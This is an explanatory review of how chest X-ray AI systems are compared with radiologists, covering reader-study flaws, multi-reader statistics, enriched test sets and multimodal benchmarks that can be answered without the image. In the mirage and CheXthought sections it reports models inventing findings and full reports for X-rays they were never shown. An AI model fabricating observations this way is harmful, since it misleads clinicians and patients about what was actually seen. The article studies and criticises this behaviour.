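| Often a side view | Frontal view only | Model |
| Earlier X-rays, if there are any | None | Model |
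| Free-text report | A label for each of 14 findings | Model |
| Full-size image | Model gets 224 × 224 pixels | Radiologists |

Rajpurkar and colleagues list the missing side view and patient history as limitations. They cite evidence that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need the side view, so they expected the study to underestimate performance. But only the radiologists had to work without information they normally use, because CheXNet had trained only on frontal images and had never received a patient's history.

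The patient's history matters a lot for pneumonia. Rajpurkar and colleagues give the example of an abnormal lung in a patient with fever and a cough, where "pneumonia" is the appropriate word. Without the history, a radiologist may prefer a less specific word such as "infiltration" or "consolidation". The form had a separate label for each of these three words, but only the pneumonia label counted towards the F1 score. A cautious radiologist who saw the abnormality but marked only "consolidation" could therefore be scored as having missed pneumonia.

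### Nine radiologists and 14 findings

*Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018), a larger study by the group behind CheXNet, tested its successor, CheXNeXt, on 420 frontal images from ChestX-ray14. The group picked the images so that each of the 14 findings had at least 50 positive cases according to the report-derived labels. Three chest specialists with an average of 15 years of experience labelled the images, and their majority vote was the reference standard. Nine other readers took the test. Six were board-certified radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience, and three were senior residents, who are doctors near the end of their specialist training.

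CheXNeXt averages ten networks of the same type as CheXNet. The labels derived from reports miss many findings, so the researchers first trained a set of networks on those labels, used those networks to add positive labels to the training images, and then trained new networks on the relabeled images. This improved performance on 11 findings and reduced it on three.

The readers gave only yes-or-no answers, so for each finding the researchers fitted a smooth curve through the nine operating points and used the area under it as the radiologists' AUC. They had to assume the curve was symmetric, and they call the comparison imperfect.

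| Finding | Radiologists' AUC | CheXNeXt's AUC | Difference (99.6% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.808 | 0.862 | 0.053 (0.003 to 0.101) |
| Consolidation | 0.841 | 0.893 | 0.052 (−0.001 to 0.101) |
| Pneumonia | 0.823 | 0.851 | 0.028 (−0.087 to 0.125) |
| Mass | 0.886 | 0.909 | 0.024 (−0.041 to 0.080) |
| Pleural thickening | 0.779 | 0.798 | 0.019 (−0.056 to 0.094) |
| Edema | 0.910 | 0.924 | 0.015 (−0.038 to 0.060) |
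| Pneumothorax | 0.940 | 0.944 | 0.004 (−0.040 to 0.051) |
| Pleural effusion | 0.900 | 0.901 | 0.000 (−0.042 to 0.040) |
| Nodule | 0.899 | 0.894 | −0.005 (−0.058 to 0.044) |
| Infiltration | 0.734 | 0.721 | −0.013 (−0.107 to 0.067) |
| Enlarged heart | 0.888 | 0.831 | −0.057 (−0.113 to −0.007) |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | 0.897 | 0.806 | −0.091 (−0.198 to 0.016) |
| Hiatal hernia | 0.985 | 0.851 | −0.133 (−0.236 to −0.055) |
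| Emphysema | 0.911 | 0.704 | −0.208 (−0.508 to −0.003) |

The intervals are wider than the usual 95% intervals because 14 tests at that level would have about an even chance of producing at least one false difference. Rajpurkar and colleagues conclude that CheXNeXt reached radiologist level on 11 findings. It was significantly better than the radiologists on one and not significantly different on the other ten. Fibrosis is one of the ten because its interval just included zero, even though CheXNeXt trailed by more on fibrosis than on enlarged hearts, where it was significantly worse.

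The algorithm beat the radiologists only on atelectasis, and the form the radiologists filled in may be part of the reason. They had to mark every finding, however minor, and Rajpurkar and colleagues say that a radiologist at work may reasonably leave out atelectasis when there are other findings.

The form also explains most of the model's lead on masses. The board-certified radiologists caught 49.5% of them and CheXNeXt 75.4%. A mass is a larger nodule, and the radiologists often marked "nodule" where the specialists marked "mass". When the researchers merged the two labels, the radiologists caught 66.7% and CheXNeXt 72.3%.

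CheXNeXt's worst result was on emphysema, with an AUC of 0.704. CheXNet had reached 0.937, but it was scored against the dataset's own labels, which were derived from radiology reports. The two networks and their test images also differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, part of the drop is probably because the emphysema label, as Oakden-Rayner observed, mixes a lung disease with air trapped under the skin. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggest instead that emphysema is hard for the model because it changes both lungs symmetrically.

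The CheXNeXt paper also reports that the algorithm agreed with the specialists on 82.8% of labels, and that the board-certified radiologists agreed with them on 67.5%. The 67.5% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, so the AUCs are a safer basis for comparison. On masses, nodules, consolidation and effusion, the sensitivities and specificities imply that the board-certified radiologists were right on roughly 85% of images. To average 67.5% overall, they would need to be right on only about 60% for the other ten findings, which include hernia and pneumothorax, where they did very well.

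The radiologists took 240 minutes on average to label the 420 images, or about 34 seconds each, and CheXNeXt took 1.5 minutes. Rajpurkar and colleagues think the test conditions led them to underestimate both the radiologists and the model. Neither had side views, patient histories or earlier X-rays. The radiologists viewed images 1,024 pixels wide and the model was given images 512 pixels wide, while hospital images are over 2,000 pixels wide. The specialists who set the reference labels had no CT scans or laboratory results, and all the images came from one institution.

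### What the patient's history adds

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how much worse radiologists do without the patient's history. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read X-rays remotely for US hospitals, and used the X-rays of 324 Stanford patients. Each radiologist read X-rays in four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the history, with AI predictions, and with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was the model that Irvin and colleagues had trained on CheXpert, which takes only the image as input.

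The researchers used three designs because each has a weakness:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 per condition, and never saw a patient twice. This rules out memory effects but does not show how one radiologist's reading of one patient changes.
- 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Nobody could remember a prediction they had not yet seen, but a second look might help by itself.

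Readers set a slider to the probability of each finding and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, who did have the history, set the reference standard. The researchers averaged the specialists' probabilities and counted a finding as present if the average was above 0.5.

The AI's AUC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. Having the history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the reference standard by 4.0%, which is only about 0.01 of a gap of about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and fell when the AI was unsure.

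Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence. Suppose the odds of a finding start out even, and a faint shadow leads both the radiologist and the AI to put them at 2 to 1. Independent evidence would justify combined odds of 4 to 1, but if both are reacting to the same shadow, the right answer is closer to 2 to 1. The radiologists' readings and the AI's predictions did contain different information. The best possible combination of the AI's prediction with a radiologist's reading that used the patient's history had an AUC of 0.88.

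The 78% may make the AI look better than it is, because the AI had trained on Stanford X-rays while most of the radiologists worked elsewhere. The 4.0% probably understates the value of ordinary clinical information. The main analysis covers two broad categories, airspace opacity and abnormalities of the heart and central chest, and a patient's history helps less with seeing an opacity than with deciding whether it is pus, blood or fluid. The experiment also could not measure the value of earlier X-rays, because none of the patients had any. But the specialists knew the history, which gave an advantage to readers who also knew it.

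Agarwal and colleagues offered some readers a bonus for accuracy, and it made no significant difference. Their readers were also about as accurate as the radiologists who had first read the same X-rays in the hospital. Both results weigh against the common objection that radiologists don't try as hard in reader studies as they do at work.

Agarwal and colleagues first released the paper in July 2023, and it was still a working paper in August 2026. Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, published the readings as a dataset called Collab-CXR, which covers 104 findings.

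Other researchers have since used the dataset to study how to divide cases between AI and people. Some studies, including *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) and *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), leave out the readings that used the patient's history. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* calls this the fair comparison because the AI sees only the X-ray. In the hospital study *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), by contrast, junior radiologists had the full history and earlier images, and the AI's prompt included the main points of the history.

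A study that tests whether software or radiologists read an image better should give both the same information. But a hospital that wants to know whether software can do a radiologist's job needs a comparison in which the radiologists have everything they normally have.

### Why a handful of readers can decide the result

Three or four radiologists are a small sample of a profession whose members differ widely in skill, so the same model can do well in one study and badly in another depending on whom each study picks. If a model is better than 78% of radiologists, as in the Agarwal experiment, a study that picks three at random has a 47% chance of finding that the model beats all three, a 40% chance of finding that it beats two, and a 12% chance of finding that it beats one or none.

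Averages have the same problem. Suppose a third of radiologists have an AUC of 0.90, a third 0.84 and a third 0.78, and a model has 0.84, the same as their average. A study recruits three radiologists at random and tests them on enough images to measure each AUC exactly. There are 27 equally likely combinations. In seven, the three average 0.84 and the study correctly shows a tie. In ten, they average 0.82 or less and the model appears better than radiologists. In the other ten, they average 0.86 or more and the model appears worse. More images would not help, because the error comes from the choice of readers.

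The standard remedy is multi-reader multi-case analysis, which treats both the readers and the images as samples from larger populations. In the simplest version, the variance of the readers' average score has three parts:

variance = V(readers) / R + V(images) / N + V(reader × image) / (R × N)

R is the number of readers and N is the number of images. The last term covers images that some readers find hard and others find easy. In the example, V(readers) is 0.0024. Suppose also that 500 images alone would give a standard error of 0.015, and ignore the last term.

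| Readers | Images | Standard error of the average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 0.029 |
| 30 | 500 | 0.017 |

The error in the estimate falls by almost half with ten times as many readers, but barely changes with ten times as many images. The bootstrap in the CheXNet and CheXNeXt papers resamples only the images, so it leaves out the variation between readers.

*Diagnostic effect of artificial intelligence solution for referable thoracic abnormalities* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz test, a common form of multi-reader multi-case analysis. The test recalculates each reader's AUC with one image left out at a time, to see how much each image contributes, and then runs an analysis of variance over readers and images. Agarwal and colleagues get similar protection by allowing for errors that are correlated within each radiologist and within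 each patient.

The analysis can only generalize to radiologists like those who took part. They are usually volunteers, often from one or two teaching hospitals, and no formula corrects for this selection.

### Experience and specialty

Jin and colleagues had 12 physicians read 230 chest X-rays, with each patient's age, sex and main complaint. The physicians gave confidence scores, so an AUC can be calculated for each reader from those scores. The reference standard came from CT scans and medical records. The commercial AI, Lunit INSIGHT, had an AUC of 0.901 on the same images.

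| Three readers from each group | AUC of each reader | Group average | Is the AI's lead significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest radiologists | 0.903, 0.900, 0.859 | 0.887 | No (p = 0.58) |
| Other board-certified radiologists | 0.892, 0.862, 0.854 | 0.870 | No (p = 0.12) |
| Radiology residents | 0.871, 0.843, 0.820 | 0.845 | Yes (p = 0.03) |
| Pulmonologists (lung physicians) | 0.863, 0.839, 0.825 | 0.842 | Yes (p = 0.01) |

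The same AI result could support "better than physicians" or "comparable to radiologists", depending on which rows a paper includes. With three readers in a group, the tests have little power to detect differences, so the first two rows do not establish equality. Job titles are a rough guide to skill, since the best resident did better than the weakest chest radiologist.

Papers do not always make clear who their "radiologists" are. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* describes three radiologists, but two are residents and the third is board-certified with eight years of experience. In CheXNeXt, a third of the nine readers were residents, though the researchers also reported the two groups separately. Including residents is reasonable if they would read the X-rays in practice, as they often do at night, but it usually lowers the human score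 that a model has to match.

Some studies compare the AI with a single physician who is not a radiologist. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, compared a commercial system with one emergency physician on 920 patients who also had a CT scan. The comparison is useful in practice because emergency physicians often have to act on an X-ray before a radiologist has seen it. But with only one reader, it can't show how much emergency physicians differ from one another, however many patients are included.

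In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed how AI assistance affected 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, a chest specialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how much a radiologist benefited, and weaker readers did not consistently gain more than strong ones. The AI's errors mattered more than these characteristics.

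### How an enriched test set changes the reading

CheXNeXt's 420 images had at least 50 positive labels for each of 14 findings, an average of at least about 1.7 per image. Enriching a test set with positive cases raises F1 scores and may also change how radiologists read the images.

A sensible radiologist considers how common a disease is as well as what is on the image. Suppose a shadow is five times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, as in a clinic, the odds are 1 to 19 before looking at the image and 5 to 19 afterwards, a probability of 21%. If 30% have it, as in an enriched study set, the same shadow raises the probability to 68%. A radiologist who reports pneumonia above 50% would report it in the study but not in the clinic. Sensitivity would therefore be higher in the study, and specificity lower. The AUC should change less,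 since the radiologist moves along the same ROC curve.

Rajpurkar and colleagues did not tell the radiologists how common the findings were, but after a few dozen images a radiologist would notice that almost none were normal. Whether the radiologists adjusted for this is unknown. Neither CheXNeXt nor the Agarwal experiment varied the share of abnormal images, so neither could measure the effect.

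A model with a fixed threshold cannot adjust to an enriched test set. The researchers chose CheXNeXt's thresholds to maximize F1 on a separate tuning set, where the findings were presumably much rarer. Those thresholds were probably too strict for the enriched set, which would lower the model's F1 and sensitivity but not its AUC. Enrichment can therefore put either the model or the radiologists at a disadvantage, depending on the score and on how the radiologists respond to it.

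Rajpurkar and colleagues picked the extra positive cases using labels derived from radiology reports, so most of them showed findings that a hospital radiologist had already noticed and written down. Cases with findings that the radiologist overlooked could enter the set only by chance, yet a second reader would be most useful in those cases.

Jin and colleagues avoided enrichment by drawing their 230 images at random from 6,006 consecutive patients at lung clinics. But they had selected those patients from 26,988 by keeping only those with a CT scan close in time to the X-ray. As a result, 60% of the test patients had an abnormality that needed attention, far more than a screening program would find. On all 6,006 patients, the AI's specificity was 0.723, so it flagged more than a quarter of those without such an abnormality.

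### How many studies make a fair comparison

*A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (Liu, Faes and colleagues, 2019) covered any disease and any type of medical image. Of 31,587 search results, 82 studies qualified. Only 25 of these tested the model on outside data, and only 14 of the 25 tested the model and the clinicians on the same sample. In those 14, pooled sensitivity was 87.0% for the models and 86.4% for the clinicians, and pooled specificity was 92.5% for the models and 90.5% for the clinicians. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models and clinicians are equivalent, but they used the most accurate result from each study and stress that poor reporting makes the figures hard to interpret.

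*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the design of studies comparing AI with clinicians. Of 81 non-randomized studies, nine were prospective and six took place in a real clinical setting. The median comparison group had four experts. Even so, 61 of the 81 abstracts described the AI as at least comparable to clinicians.

Studies in some fields may now use more readers. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a 2025 review of cancer research, found that 40 of 56 studies compared a model with clinicians, with an average of 12 clinicians per model (range 1 to 109). That average could hide many small studies, and the review included only models that had passed external validation, so its studies are probably better than most.

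Strict reviews still find few studies to include. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in Detecting Lung Nodules* (2025), which covers CT and MRI, included six of the 126 papers it assessed in full. It excluded 38 because they were retrospective and had no radiologist comparison. Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, searched the literature in April 2026 and summarized the studies without pooling their results.

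*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends STARD, the 2015 standard for studies of diagnostic tests. An international group consulted more than 240 people to develop it. The guideline has 40 items, of which 14 are new and four are modified, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows it.

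Several items in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* cover weaknesses of the chest X-ray studies. Authors should now report:

- who annotated the data, with what experience, and whether they did so during patient care or afterwards;
- whether those who set the reference standard had clinical information or the AI's results;
- whether the researchers fixed the threshold in advance;
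- how they decided on the sample size;
- whether the disease is as common in the data as among the patients the tool is meant for.

One new item on the checklist would require a paper like CheXNeXt to state that its test set was enriched. But none of the 40 items is specifically about the clinicians a model is compared with. A paper could complete the checklist without reporting how many radiologists took part, how many were residents, or whether they saw the patient's history.

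## Test questions that can be answered without the image

In the tests described so far, radiologists and models marked findings as present or absent. Vision-language models reply in sentences, so researchers now often test them with exam questions like those given to medical students. This adds a new way to get a high score, because a model that is good with words may work out the answer from the text of the question without using the X-ray.

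### How a radiology report becomes an exam question

Early question sets were small. VQA-RAD, from 2018, had 3,515 questions about 315 images, according to *ReXVQA*. Developers later produced sets of several hundred thousand questions, mostly by filling templates with findings from radiology reports.

The developers of ReXVQA wanted more varied questions and had a language model, GPT-4o, write them. They started from about 160,000 studies at four US health systems and ended up with about 696,000 questions:

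1. GPT-4o rewrites each report as bullet points.
2. GPT-4o turns the bullet points into questions with four options, a correct answer and an explanation.
3. Software rejects near-duplicates and questions with a faulty format.
4. Board-certified radiologists review a sample of 100 questions from every 1,000.

In one example, the correct option was mild scarring at the base of the left lung, but three models chose pleural effusion or consolidation. About 73% of the questions ask whether a finding is present, and another 21% ask for a likely diagnosis.

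GPT-4o worked only from the reports, because the developers feared that it would invent findings if it also had the images. The correct answers therefore follow the reports, including their omissions. When radiologists compared 200 questions with the X-rays, they found one mismatch. An early review of 120 questions had found 13 with more than one right option, most often questions about which finding was absent. The developers then revised their instructions to GPT-4o, and a later check of 300 questions found two errors.

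### Three residents and 198 questions

The developers tested eight models on 41,007 private questions. MedGemma, a Google model trained for medicine, answered 83.2% correctly, and the next best model 66.6%. Three radiology residents then answered questions on 200 randomly chosen cases. MedGemma scored 83.84% on these, and the residents scored 77.27%, 69.70% and 65.66%. These percentages are consistent with 198 scored questions, with 166 correct answers from MedGemma and 153, 138 and 130 from the residents.

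The developers call this the first instance of AI consistently surpassing expert human evaluation of chest X-rays. That claim goes well beyond the data, partly because the experts were residents and partly because MedGemma beat the best of them by only 13 questions. If the two made their mistakes independently, that lead is about 1.6 standard errors, short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require. It would pass 1.96 if both missed at least 17 of the same questions, which is possible because some questions are harder than others. MedGemma's lead over the other two residents is clear.

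Two models did much better on questions about absent findings than on questions about present ones. Eagle2, a general-purpose model, got 86% on absent findings and 54% on present ones, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got 86% and 62%. Radiologists rule out the same few findings in report after report, so a model may be able to use general knowledge of how reports read to guess which option is absent. MedGemma scored 85% on both types, so this can't be the whole explanation of its result.

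### A text model trained on the questions alone

In March 2026, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that cannot process images, on 100,000 of ReXVQA's public questions with the X-rays removed. Its developer had released the model about nine months before the benchmark came out, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions. On the held-out test, the model scored higher than every image model and more than 10% above the radiologists.

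The model can only have learned regularities in the text. Some of these are facts about patients, such as which findings are common. Others probably come from how the questions were made. The correct option restates something a radiologist wrote about a real patient, while GPT-4o made up the other three. Made-up options may differ in length, detail or plausibility. Reviewers who read one question at a time are unlikely to notice a pattern that shows only over thousands. Keeping the test questions private did not help, since GPT-4o wrote them the same way as the public ones.

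This doesn't show that MedGemma ignored the X-rays. The text model had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, while the ReXVQA developers appear to have tested the image models without such training. Measuring how much MedGemma relied on the images would require running it on the same questions without them, and the developers' results include no such test. Their safeguards addressed other problems. They used none of the eight models to write the questions, and they tried to filter out any that an internet search could answer.

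Scoring higher than the residents on this benchmark is not evidence of skill at reading X-rays if a model that cannot process images can do it too.

### The mirage score

The same researchers gave frontier models the questions from six benchmarks, some medical and some general, but left out the images without telling the models. The models often described images that did not exist, which the researchers call a mirage. GPT-5, for instance, wrote a structured report on a chest X-ray it had not been given and concluded that the X-ray was normal. In a hospital, this could happen when an upload fails.

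The mirage score is the share of its accuracy that a model keeps without images:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

On average, the frontier models kept 70 to 80%. The researchers also published counts for three models on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 five-option medical questions. The table's last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Share kept after subtracting chance |
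|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

The last column matters because guessing alone gives a mirage score above zero. With five options, guessing gives 20% accuracy, which for GPT-5.1 would be a mirage score of 31%. The effect is much larger with yes-or-no questions. A model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 71%. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes-or-no questions in this experiment, so part of the 70 to 80% is due to chance.

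Some of the remaining accuracy without images is legitimate. Of the 2,000 MedXpertQA-MM questions, 448 concern treatment and 353 concern basic science, and a good doctor could also answer some of those from the text alone. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate of the three models with images and kept the smallest share of its accuracy without them.

GPT-5.1's accuracy without images fell on all three benchmarks tested when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. They think a model that answers as if it had the image uses cues in the text that it doesn't use when told to guess. If so, the usual control, in which researchers remove the image and ask for a guess, underestimates how well models can answer from the text alone.

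### Removing the questions that models answer blind

The researchers propose a fix, B-Clean, that works on any existing benchmark. Every model being compared first answers all the questions without images. B-Clean deletes every question that at least one model gets right, and the models then answer the remaining ones with images. An optional extra step trains a text-only model, like the one for ReXVQA, and deletes the questions it gets right too.

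Without the optional step, the procedure deleted 74 to 77% of the questions in MedXpertQA-MM and two other benchmarks, neither of them about chest X-rays. Accuracy on MedXpertQA-MM fell from 65.5% to 41.1% for GPT-5.1 and from 77.8% to 52.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

The method also deletes many sound questions. If three models guess at random among five options, at least one is right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions, so B-Clean would delete about half of a perfect benchmark. Some questions survive because their most plausible answer is wrong. This probably explains why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned version of MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, below the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers say the cleaned scores are valid only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

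### Swapping the X-ray and keeping the question

Lotfinia and colleagues deleted no questions and changed the X-ray instead. Their 2,548 yes-or-no questions all draw on the MIMIC-CXR family of datasets:

- 452 ask about a finding that is present, and that a radiologist has marked with a box;
- 1,400 ask about a finding that is present in 650 cases and absent in 750;
- 696 quote a sentence and ask whether it describes the X-ray. In 576 of these, the sentence contains a planted error.

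Five of the eight systems received both the question and the image. Two were text-only controls, language models that received only the question. The last received only the image and was a simple classifier using image features from RAD-DINO, the model trained on X-rays without reports.

The researchers replaced the X-ray with one from another patient. In a same-label swap, the correct answer stayed the same, and in an opposite-label swap, it was reversed. They then computed two rates over the answers that had been correct on the original X-ray. The unrelated-image answer rate is the share that stays the same after a same-label swap, and the opposite-label flip rate is the share that changes after an opposite-label swap. A system that read every X-ray correctly would get 100% on both. A system that ignores the image gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one that answers at random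 gets 50% on both.

At the measured rates for Gemma-4-26B, a general model from Google, 223 of every 1,000 correct answers change when the X-ray is swapped for another with the same label, although they should not. When the replacement has the opposite label, 536 change, as they should, and the other 464 stay the same and are now wrong. Lotfinia and colleagues call the difference between the two rates of change, here about 31 percentage points, the swap specificity premium. It measures how much more often answers change when the finding changes than when only the picture does. It equals Youden's J on the replacement X-rays, so it is zero for any system that gives the same answer regardless of the image, however often that answer is right.

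| System | Accuracy, all questions | Balanced accuracy where the image is needed | Unrelated-image answer rate | Opposite-label flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 63.4% | 77.7% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 61.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 57.4% | 76.1% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 48.9% | 86.4% | 15.0% |
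| MedGemma-27B-text (text only) | 55.3% | 53.0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 40.7% | 43.3% | 100% | 0% |
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 72.2% | 66.0% | 82.3% | 59.5% |

The classifier could not answer the questions about quoted sentences, so its first two figures cover fewer questions.

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, received the X-rays but answered yes to every question. Swapping the X-ray for one with the same label changed Mistral-Small's answers about as often as swapping it for one with the opposite label, so the changes had little to do with the finding. The other three models and the classifier used the image, but they kept 40 to 52% of their originally correct answers when the X-ray was replaced with one from a patient with the opposite label. The pattern was the same on a second set of 1,380 questions from CheXpert.

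The text-only version of MedGemma scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that had the image. It answered yes to 93% of questions about whether a finding was present. It therefore scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, higher than Gemma-4-26B. Answering yes every time would have scored 100% on those questions. On the 1,400 questions where the finding was sometimes absent, answering yes so often gave it a balanced accuracy of 49.5%, no better than chance.

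### What the swaps show about models that use the image

On questions that need the image, Gemma-4-26B beat the text-only control by 10.4 points of balanced accuracy, Qwen3-VL by 7.7 and MedGemma-1.5 by 4.6. These models get some information from the X-ray, but less than their overall accuracy suggests. On the quoted sentences, Gemma-4 and Qwen3-VL did no better than the control in balanced accuracy. The RAD-DINO classifier, which has no language ability, scored higher than every language model on the questions about findings.

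A model that keeps its answer after an opposite-label swap may still be right. Most of the labels come from software that reads reports, so some of the "opposite" X-rays will have the wrong label. The swap also can't show which part of the image a model uses. A changed answer may be a response to the disease, a chest drain, or the look of a bedside X-ray. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the replacement images by label alone.

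They also replaced every X-ray with the same noise image or the same photograph of a cat. The three multimodal models that use the image then answered "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding, and Gemma-4 often declined to answer because the picture showed no chest. Their remaining accuracy was the share of questions for which "no" was correct. The mirage score has the same weakness, because accuracy without images depends on a model's default answer and how often that answer is correct.

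Another test blacked out the box that a radiologist had drawn around the finding. Only 17 to 34% of the three models' correct answers changed, against 3 to 15% when a box of the same size covered a distant corner or a matching position elsewhere. This is weaker evidence against the models than it appears, because two radiologists given the same test changed 38% and 13% of their correct answers. A box seldom covers all the evidence, particularly for findings such as edema that spread through both lungs.

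The models were no more confident when an answer depended on the marked area of the image. Qwen3-VL's average confidence was 82% for correct answers that changed when that area was blacked out and 94% for those that did not. A hospital therefore can't use a model's confidence to check that the model based its answer on the finding.

### Two radiologists on the same questions

Two board-certified radiologists, both co-authors of the paper, answered the same questions as the systems on 200 of the X-rays. The finding was present in half of them. The radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

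Most of the gap comes from false alarms. The radiologists wrongly said yes on 14% and 26% of the X-rays without the finding, compared with 40 to 49% for the systems that use the image. On X-rays with the finding, the radiologists caught 86% and 90%, and these systems caught 73 to 95%. On the scale of the swap premium, the radiologists score 72 and 64 points and these systems score 23 to 42. The comparison is rough because the radiologists' figures come from original X-rays and a smaller set.

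On a second set of 80 X-rays, all showing the finding, the ranking reversed. LLaVA-Med, which always says yes, scored 100%, the text-only control scored 83.8%, and the majority vote of three radiologists scored 76.3%. Someone who published only this second result could report that AI had beaten three radiologists, even though the system's answer never depends on the X-ray.

### CheXthought's tests of image use

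Sharma and colleagues ran similar checks for CheXthought, their collection of radiologists' spoken reasoning. They tested MedGemma 1.5, the general model Qwen3-VL-8B and two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B that they had trained on the radiologists' reasoning. One of these, CheXthought-VLM, was also trained on records of where the radiologists looked.

First they asked each model to interpret a chest X-ray, without attaching one. All four models, including the two trained on radiologists' reasoning, reported findings every time. In the swap study, Gemma-4 refused to answer any question about a finding when it had no image. The two studies used different models and prompts, and a request to "interpret this CXR" presupposes an image more strongly than a yes-or-no question does.

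Sharma and colleagues blacked out the region relevant to each finding and counted how often the model still reported it. MedGemma 1.5 did so in 47% of cases, the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B in 20% and CheXthought-VLM in 4%. A low rate is good only if the model can find the abnormality when it is visible. On 600 X-rays from two other datasets, the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B got 4.3% of the abnormal cases right and CheXthought-VLM got 54.3%, so their 20% and 4% rates are not directly comparable.

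One test gave the models a series of X-rays from one patient in the correct order, in reverse and shuffled. MedGemma 1.5 described the course of the disease correctly in 59% of cases when the X-rays were in the correct order and 24% when they were reversed, which would happen if it relied partly on an expected course, such as recovery. CheXthought-VLM was correct in 95% and 87% of cases. The test resembles an image swap, since the question stays the same while the right answer changes.

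The earlier version of MedGemma scored 83% on ReXVQA's four-option questions. Version 1.5 scored 58.2% on the yes-or-no questions in the swap study, and 58.5% when Sharma and colleagues had it list the findings on the 600 X-rays. The datasets differ, and some of their labels are unreliable, but a newer version should not score 25 points lower on yes-or-no questions, where a random guess is right half the time instead of a quarter, unless the four-option questions contained clues to their answers.

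### Frontier general models against radiologists

General-purpose models such as GPT and Claude have been compared directly with radiologists on chest X-rays less often than specialised software has. *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* points out that some of the early promising results came from tests that gave the models clinical information along with the image. That information may contain part of the answer.

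Sharma and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions. They ran a blinded comparison of reasoning by doctors and three AI models on 300 X-rays, half of them normal. The models had to use the same step-by-step format as the doctors, and graders scored each text from 1 to 5.

| Quality | Doctors | GPT 5.2 | MedGemma 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers all findings | 4.67 | 4.25 | 4.17 | 4.03 |
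| Evidence supports conclusion | 4.84 | 4.37 | 3.99 | 4.26 |
| Factually correct | 4.88 | 4.19 | 4.12 | 3.83 |
| Correct location | 4.88 | 3.79 | 4.34 | 3.50 |
| Overall | 4.81 | 4.14 | 4.13 | 3.89 |

The doctors scored highest on every measure. The general models were weakest on location, especially on abnormal X-rays, which had findings to locate. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2.96 for location on abnormal X-rays and about 4.1 on normal ones, while GPT 5.2 scored 3.42 and about 4.2. A model can name a likely disease from general knowledge, but it needs the image to get the side right.

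The graders may have recognized some of the human texts, because the doctors dictated them and dictation reads differently from a model's prose. That could have widened the gap on all the measures, but it would not explain why two of the models did so much worse on location than on the other measures.

In the same project, on a separate set of 300 X-rays, the three models disagreed with the doctors on 32.3% of judgements about findings, and the doctors disagreed with one another on 31.8%. The models would therefore come out about level with radiologists on the kind of agreement test used for CheXNet. But average agreement doesn't show which mistakes each side makes, and the graders clearly preferred the doctors' reasoning. These scores are from early 2026, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since.

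### A benchmark that its owner keeps partly private

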